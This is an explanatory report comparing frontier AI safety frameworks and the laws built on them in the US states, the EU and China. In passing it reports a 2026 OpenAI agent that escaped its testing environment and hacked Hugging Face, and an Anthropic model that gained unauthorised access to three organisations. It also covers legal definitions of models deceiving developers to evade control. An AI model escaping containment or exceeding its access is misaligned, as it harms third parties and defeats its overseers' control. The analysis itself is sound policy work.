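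The differences matter most for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI's High level comes much earlier, when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach its Critical level is to sustain, for several months, a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is a substantial acceleration over historical rates, which it doesn't quantify. Meta and xAI had no threshold for AI research. If progress had doubled at every company, Anthropic would have declared its threshold met, while OpenAI would probably have been between its two levels.

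A headline saying that a company has crossed a safety threshold therefore means little unless the reader knows whose threshold it is. Because thresholds differ, there is also no single American standard for a Chinese or European company to adopt, although the five companies share a way of organising their safety commitments.

### Why the format arose in the United States

No federal agency in the United States licenses AI models, so American companies wrote their safety commitments for the public, politicians, researchers and their own staff rather than for a regulator.

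In July 2023, at the White House's request, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged to test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. They did not say which test results would stop a release, so a company could get alarming results, release the model anyway and still keep its pledge.

In 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals) worked with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, to develop and pitch the idea of a responsible scaling policy. The idea is a natural one for an evaluator, since a test for dangerous abilities is not much use unless somebody has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. After Anthropic adopted such a policy, OpenAI published a draft of its own in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024.

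The format also suited how these three companies make money. They sell access to closed models, which lets them keep control after release, and most of the ASL-3 package depends on that control. Meta released the weights of its Llama models openly, and its framework depends much more on the decision whether to release a model at all. Both kinds of company were subject to the same federal law, so this difference supports the business explanation.

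The lack of licensing only partly explains the American format. Europe had no licensing for general-purpose models in 2023 either, because the AI Act had not yet come into force, yet Mistral wrote no framework. Having no regulator left room for the format, but somebody still had to invent it and persuade companies to use it, and the people who did so worked closely with a few American laboratories. The format's American origin therefore looks more like a historical accident than a result of American law or culture, which suggests that it could spread elsewhere if companies had a reason to adopt it. Lawmakers have already borrowed from it, and GovAI counts the frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

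### Can a company rewrite its own thresholds?

The main objection to the format is that a company can move its own limits when they become inconvenient. Anthropic offers the best record for judging this objection because it publishes old versions of its policy and a list of changes.

Some of Anthropic's changes to the policy look bad. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models had reached the threshold for automating entry-level research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and version 3.4 no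 longer has that threshold.

Anthropic argued that testing every three months forced its teams to rush when they could have been improving their methods. It said it excluded insiders because the weapons threat came mostly from many users getting past the filters, and few employees could steal a model. It calls the policy a "living document" and argues that nobody can write good thresholds years in advance for a technology that changes this fast. It has found detailed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid".

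This reply is fair when it comes to the thresholds themselves. Some of the early ones were poor, and a company that stuck to them would have spent effort on the wrong dangers. Anthropic's handling of the AI research threshold is also some evidence of good faith. It narrowed the threshold in July 2026, when its models were close to meeting it, and could have used the new wording to put off the announcement, but it declared the threshold met four months later.

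The reply is less convincing for the consequences. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but by 2026 it promised this only in situations that depend on its competitors. Its stated reason for the change is competition, and better knowledge of the risks did not force it. Competition already existed in 2023, although a company might reasonably have hoped then that regulation or industry agreement would catch up. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

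Under Anthropic's own rules, its board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. These rules make it hard to weaken the policy quietly, but they don't let anyone outside the company block a change. Even METR, which has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than almost any other outsider, can only publish its disagreement, after Anthropic has had the chance to redact it.

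## California's SB 53 and the state laws that turn frameworks into duties

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. A state attorney general, as well as a company's own board, can now hold the company to its framework.

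### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 sorts companies by computing power and revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

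The computing limit is high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the limit.

Under SB 53, only large developers have to publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

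The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Automated AI research isn't on the list, so Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress goes beyond what California requires.

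### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- national and international standards, and industry best practice;
- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- safeguards, based on how models measure up against those thresholds;
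- review of the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself;
- outside evaluators;
- updates to the framework;
- security for unreleased model weights;
- critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own. The company chooses them, and the law does not require it to stop at any particular point, whereas even the voluntary Seoul commitments included a promise to halt. A company whose framework would hardly ever stop a release could still comply with SB 53, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed it.

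A large developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough, so companies that already published detailed cards could largely carry on as before. No official has to approve the report, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

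Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The public doesn't see these summaries.

### What companies had to change

SB 53 lets a company keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, so a broken promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of SB 53.

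Some companies had to add more than others. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but California also requires companies to address the risk of models evading human control. Requiring companies to cover their own use of their models was a bigger change to frameworks overall, because several of the 2025 frameworks focused on the decision to release.

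### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The only other incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported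 that the law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in January 2027.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the company's response.

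In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer outside the safety teams who sees a danger that breaks no rule has much less protection.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that could have to pay it. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine would.

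### Why the law keeps the American format in place

In SB 53's findings, California's lawmakers describe frontier frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, and add that not all of them report consistently enough. American law therefore doesn't explain why companies first adopted frameworks, but it is now a good explanation for why they keep them, because a large developer can no longer legally drop its framework, leave thresholds out of it or quietly ignore it.

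A developer can still weaken its framework under SB 53. The law would have allowed Anthropic to narrow its security standard at the last minute, as it did in 2025, provided the company published and justified the change within 30 days.

The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to settle how detailed frameworks should be, among other questions, as it puts the law into practice. The paper still defends the basic design, in which companies choose their own risk management practices and the government checks their claims, because companies hold much of the expertise and early rules could lock in bad policy.

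### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter on fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also replaced a computing test for large developers with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

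The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, but adds that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle them, which may leave less room for vague promises. It also adds a registration requirement, under which a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not how the model performs, so it has only a limited resemblance to China's filing system.

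Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
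| Large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois fines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York's law lacks whistleblower rules.

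The audit is the biggest addition. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, yearly from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the developer and lets it see the developer's published documents without redactions. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

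An Illinois auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. A company whose framework sets lax thresholds could therefore pass. Still, the audit would provide the outside check that voluntary frameworks have mostly lacked.

### Do these laws reach Chinese and European developers?

SB 53's definitions do not depend on where a company has its headquarters. New York's law is more explicit and applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A Chinese or European company that offers a model to New Yorkers therefore has the same duties as an American one if it exceeds both thresholds. If it is privately held, it must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

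Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance easily exceed the revenue threshold, because the law counts the whole group's revenue. A start-up may fall below it, however capable its models are. A company that trains a strong model with less computing power, perhaps because it can't buy enough advanced chips, can also stay below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even if its model is as dangerous as one above it. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's narrow scope but finds that its definition of "frontier" could be better.

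The laws have no exemption for open weights. They define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification and copying, so a large developer that releases weights needs a framework and a transparency report like any other large developer. After the release, the laws require less of the developer in practice, because its duty to report an incident starts when it discovers the incident, and it can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

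An American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for customers probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself used for training. The duties would stay with the developer in China, where a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine. A Chinese company that sells its services directly in New York has more to lose, so the RAISE Act gives it a reason to adopt the American format.

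### Where state and federal law may go next

The main dispute is whether companies should keep setting their own thresholds. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that requiring transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them.

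California is moving towards the second view. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations, published in November, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's life, order emergency shutdowns and cap AI systems that design their own successors. Newsom has also signed laws that create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves. Either plan would leave companies less free to choose their own limits.

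Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the bill as introduced would set a uniform national standard and require model cards, risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. A similar law would keep the American format and add a national audit duty like the one in Illinois.

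## The EU Code of Practice and what European developers publish under it

California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to the AI Office in Brussels. A company can therefore do everything the EU asks and still publish little, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge Mistral AI, the leading European developer.

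### From the AI Act to the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

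The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's limit. The EU's rules would therefore cover the example model with 100 billion parameters, which falls below California's limit. The EU has no revenue test for these duties, so a start-up can have the same duties as Google.

The Act uses computing power as a proxy for systemic risk, which it defines by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, or at least to give companies a quick way to contest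 the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

Article 55 says little about how a company should do all this. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives the details, and following its Safety and Security chapter is one accepted way to comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a company that follows it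 fully has not complied.

### The framework and its risk tiers

A signatory has to finish its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The Code names four risks that every signatory must cover:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, for example because a model makes it much easier to get or build such weapons.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
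- **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The Code doesn't list automated AI research as a separate risk, but treats it as a capability that can give rise to the others. It does list manipulation, but of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compared earlier, only Google DeepMind's covered it.

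For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. These tiers are effectively capability thresholds. The Code is stricter here than the Seoul commitments, which let companies use other kinds of threshold. A limit on answers to forbidden questions, like xAI's, would not satisfy the Code by itself.

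The framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, a forecast that SB 53 does not require.

Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for poor tests and for safeguards that might fail. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until they have fixed the problem. Unlike the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, the Code makes no exception for when competitors are careless. Companies still write their own criteria for what is acceptable, which was also the weakness of the promise to halt made in Seoul, but under the Code they have to justify those criteria to a regulator that can ask questions.

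### The model report, outside tests and incidents

The model report explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer hold. It includes:

- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each;
- estimates of the risk with and without safeguards;
- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions the model receives before a user writes anything;
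- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The examples are useful because a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers set up the task badly, and a reader with only the score can't tell which.

A company normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. Unlike China's regulator, the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before launch. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

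Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has searched early and properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or take instructions from its managers. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had to test Claude Mythos 5.1. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It usually can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

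A company can skip much of this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. This is a comparative threshold, which a company sets by comparing a model with existing ones instead of describing what it can do. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and it must introduce no materially different scenarios for harm. The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the company must know it well.

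Another comparative rule exempts a model from the Code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The reason is presumably that a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm, and they run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
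|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

This covers more than SB 53 does. The theft of model weights or a serious break-in at another company would count here even if nobody got hurt.

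### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of completion | A summary, under the condition explained below |
| Model report | Full text, normally by the day of release; only national security laws can justify redactions | A summary of the results and safeguards, under the same condition |
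| Outside evaluators' reports | With the model report, where confidentiality agreements allow | The evaluators control publication |
| Incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Detailed description of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | No duty to publish |

Signatories have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary of the model report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

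The chapter doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary. A company that doesn't want to publish could argue that the AI Office already has everything it needs to assess the risks. This argument is weak, because independent researchers also help to find dangers, but the chapter doesn't clearly rule it out. In California, publication is the default and a company has to explain its redactions. The two systems therefore complement each other for American companies, which give the details to the AI Office and publish a framework under California law. A European company outside California's thresholds has only the EU's duty to publish when necessary.

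### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026. The best-known American signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European signatories include Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and several smaller companies. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

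No major Chinese developer is on the list, although the Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Chinese developers that offer models with systemic risk there would have to satisfy Article 55 some other way.

The European Commission's list of signatories has shrunk since April, when it had 28 names. Eight small organisations no longer appear and one has joined, with no explanation on the list. None of the eight is a major developer, so the change reveals little about support for the safety chapter. Most of the remaining signatories don't build models near the frontier either, and for them signing mainly concerns transparency and copyright.

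Aleph Alpha in Germany is probably one of these. It signed the Code but not the Seoul commitments, and METR's December 2025 list contains no framework from it. If none of its models has systemic risk, it has no duty under the Code to write one.

Meta published a safety framework in February 2025 and declined to sign the Code a few months later. Its refusal shows that companies can treat publishing a framework and reporting to a regulator as separate decisions.

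### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to fix problems and fine them. It can also make a company take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For companies with turnover below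 €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

The EU has also changed the Act's timetable, but not for these rules. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. High-risk systems are a separate category based on what people use an AI system for.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against theft by humans or AI, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques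 de sécurité*). Not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. A company that ignores a request gets another and can then be fined for not replying.

Two incidents from the summer soon tested these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting.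 Also on 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, because it exempts research and testing. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so they may have promised more than the Commission can enforce. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have trouble acting on an accident caused by a test before release.

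The incidents also exposed a weakness in reporting. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, 高 reports. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to read everything it can now demand. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. Outsiders can't help check the full model reports because they can't see them.

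### What Mistral has promised and published

Mistral promised a framework in Seoul, but ten months after the deadline, METR's list still included none from the company. By signing the Code, Mistral also promised to write a framework for the AI Office if it has a model with systemic risk. It may well have written one since, but outsiders wouldn't necessarily know.

Much of what Mistral does publish about safety deals with harmful content. On its website, Mistral promises to keep child sexual abuse material out of its training data. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that checks other models' outputs against rules that developers write in ordinary language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). Both measures are useful, but neither shows whether Mistral's best model could help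 with a biological weapon.

Mistral's model cards are another possible source. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists the licence, prices and features among the key facts in the Mistral Medium 3.5 card. That sounds more like product documentation than an American system card, but a third party's summary is weak evidence of what a card leaves out.

Outsiders have published some mixed test results. Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025) reported on a red-teaming study that compared Mistral's models with OpenAI's. Mistral's Pixtral-Large had given advice on persuading a minor to meet for sex. Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and was working with the child-protection organisation Thorn.

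The benchmark organisation MLCommons reported a more favourable result in *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, which gave the model an overall rating of "Very Good" in a French-language test covering child exploitation, hate, weapons and other hazards. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and the MLCommons test included a filter on the model's answers, which users of downloaded weights can leave out. Neither test measures the systemic risks in the Code very well, since both mainly show how a model responds to harmful requests, not how much it would help an attacker.

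Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has openly scorned the American safety debate. In September 2026, he called it a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) reported that the company criticised players who wanted to strengthen their position in the market. Neither remark attacks the AI Act, and Mistral signed the Code, though it could have refused, as Meta did.

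### Do the systemic-risk rules cover Mistral's models?

The answer for Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025, depends on how much data Mistral used to train it. The model has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token, according to the Wikipedia article *Mistral AI*. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token counts only the parameters in use. The model would therefore reach the EU's threshold at

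10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 41 trillion. With 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. Both amounts are plausible for a large model, so this estimate can't settle the question. To reach California's limit, Mistral would have needed about 400 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely. SB 53 therefore almost certainly doesn't require Mistral to publish a framework for this model.

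In October, Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) introduced Mistral's new model, ML4, as a bet on European sovereignty in the open-weight race between the United States and China. Later that month, Mistral released its latest model for download, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported. A new flagship is more likely than an old one to exceed 10²⁵ operations, but without figures for its training, it is still uncertain whether this one does.

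The Act has some exemptions for open-source models, but they don't cover models with systemic risk. A company that releases the weights of such a model must still meet the systemic-risk duties.

### Why does Mistral publish so little?

Confidential reporting is the explanation that best fits the EU's system. Mistral can give the AI Office a full framework and model report and publish at most a summary. This could explain its silence since the Code came out, but not the missing Seoul framework, which was due five months before the Code existed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the Code and continue to publish detailed documents, so the Code doesn't require companies to say little in public.

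If Mistral's models are below the threshold, the company has no systemic-risk duties and may have written nothing for the AI Office either. That would not exempt it from the Seoul commitments, which it signed and which had no computing threshold. The exemption for similarly safe models probably helps Mistral only with its lesser releases, because it can't easily use its previous best model as the safe reference for a flagship that beats that model on the relevant benchmarks.

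Open weights give Mistral a more practical reason not to publish a safety framework. The Code takes account of how a company releases its model and requires safeguards that hold up when attackers retrain it. Such safeguards are hard to promise for a model that anyone can download and modify, and a public framework would draw attention to the problem. Open weights also let researchers test the model without asking permission, so Mistral may think it is already transparent. But Meta released weights and still wrote a framework, and Mistral keeps some of its own models closed.

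A lack of resources is a weaker explanation, because a basic framework costs much less than a full evaluation, and Cohere wrote one with a smaller budget than Google's. Outside evaluations and long reports are expensive, though, and the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail. Whether Mistral still qualifies depends on its staff numbers and finances.

The remaining explanation is that Mistral was reluctant to publish a framework. Mensch's comments suggest that the company doesn't accept the American account of frontier risk and sees little reason to copy the documents that go with it. He made them more than a year and a half after the Seoul deadline, so they are only indirect evidence of why Mistral missed it. Still, reluctance fits Mistral's record better than the other explanations, because the company makes public promises about child safety and builds moderation tools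 but had published no framework for catastrophic risks when METR checked.

The most important feature of European law here is probably that it does not clearly require developers to publish. The American companies faced pressure from competitors with frameworks and later from California, while Mistral had no comparable European rival. The AI Office could create similar pressure without new legislation by telling signatories that it considers public summaries necessary for every flagship model with systemic risk.

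## China's filing system and safety standards

Chinese AI companies write most of their safety documents for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can keep a service off the market until it meets official standards. Those standards mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers. A separate series of documents, which has no legal force, covers the main dangers addressed in the American frameworks, such as weapons and loss of control.

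### How a provider files a service

China has no general AI law. Regulators have instead issued rules for particular technologies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. The 2023 rules for generative AI apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in China. They exempt research and development that the public can't access.

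A provider has to file its service if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms use the same test. For example, the provider of a chatbot that anyone can use has to file, but a company that uses a model only inside its own factories does not.

The national standard for these services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), defines a provider as whoever offers the service, for example through a chat window or a programming interface. So a company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model is also a provider. By contrast, California's SB 53 places the duties on the company that trained the model.

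The Chinese approach leaves two gaps for frontier AI. A developer can use a powerful new model for its own research without filing anything. The standard's definition of a provider omits downloadable weights, so a company that releases weights but runs no public service may not have to file either.

One purpose of the standard is to support filing, and its assessment methods show what evidence a provider needs to have ready:

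- a library of forbidden keywords and several banks of test questions, with rules for judging the answers;
- records of where the training data came from and how much illegal content the company found in each source;
- instructions for the people who label training data, and proof that they passed an assessment;
- test results for the model, and records of new tests after every important update;
- a user agreement, a channel for complaints and a named person in charge of intellectual property.

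The provider runs these tests itself or hires a third party, and regulators can use the same methods for their own checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Cyberspace Research Institute, which works on AI policy for the regulator, said the system is meant to combine companies' own assessments, third-party verification and official spot checks.

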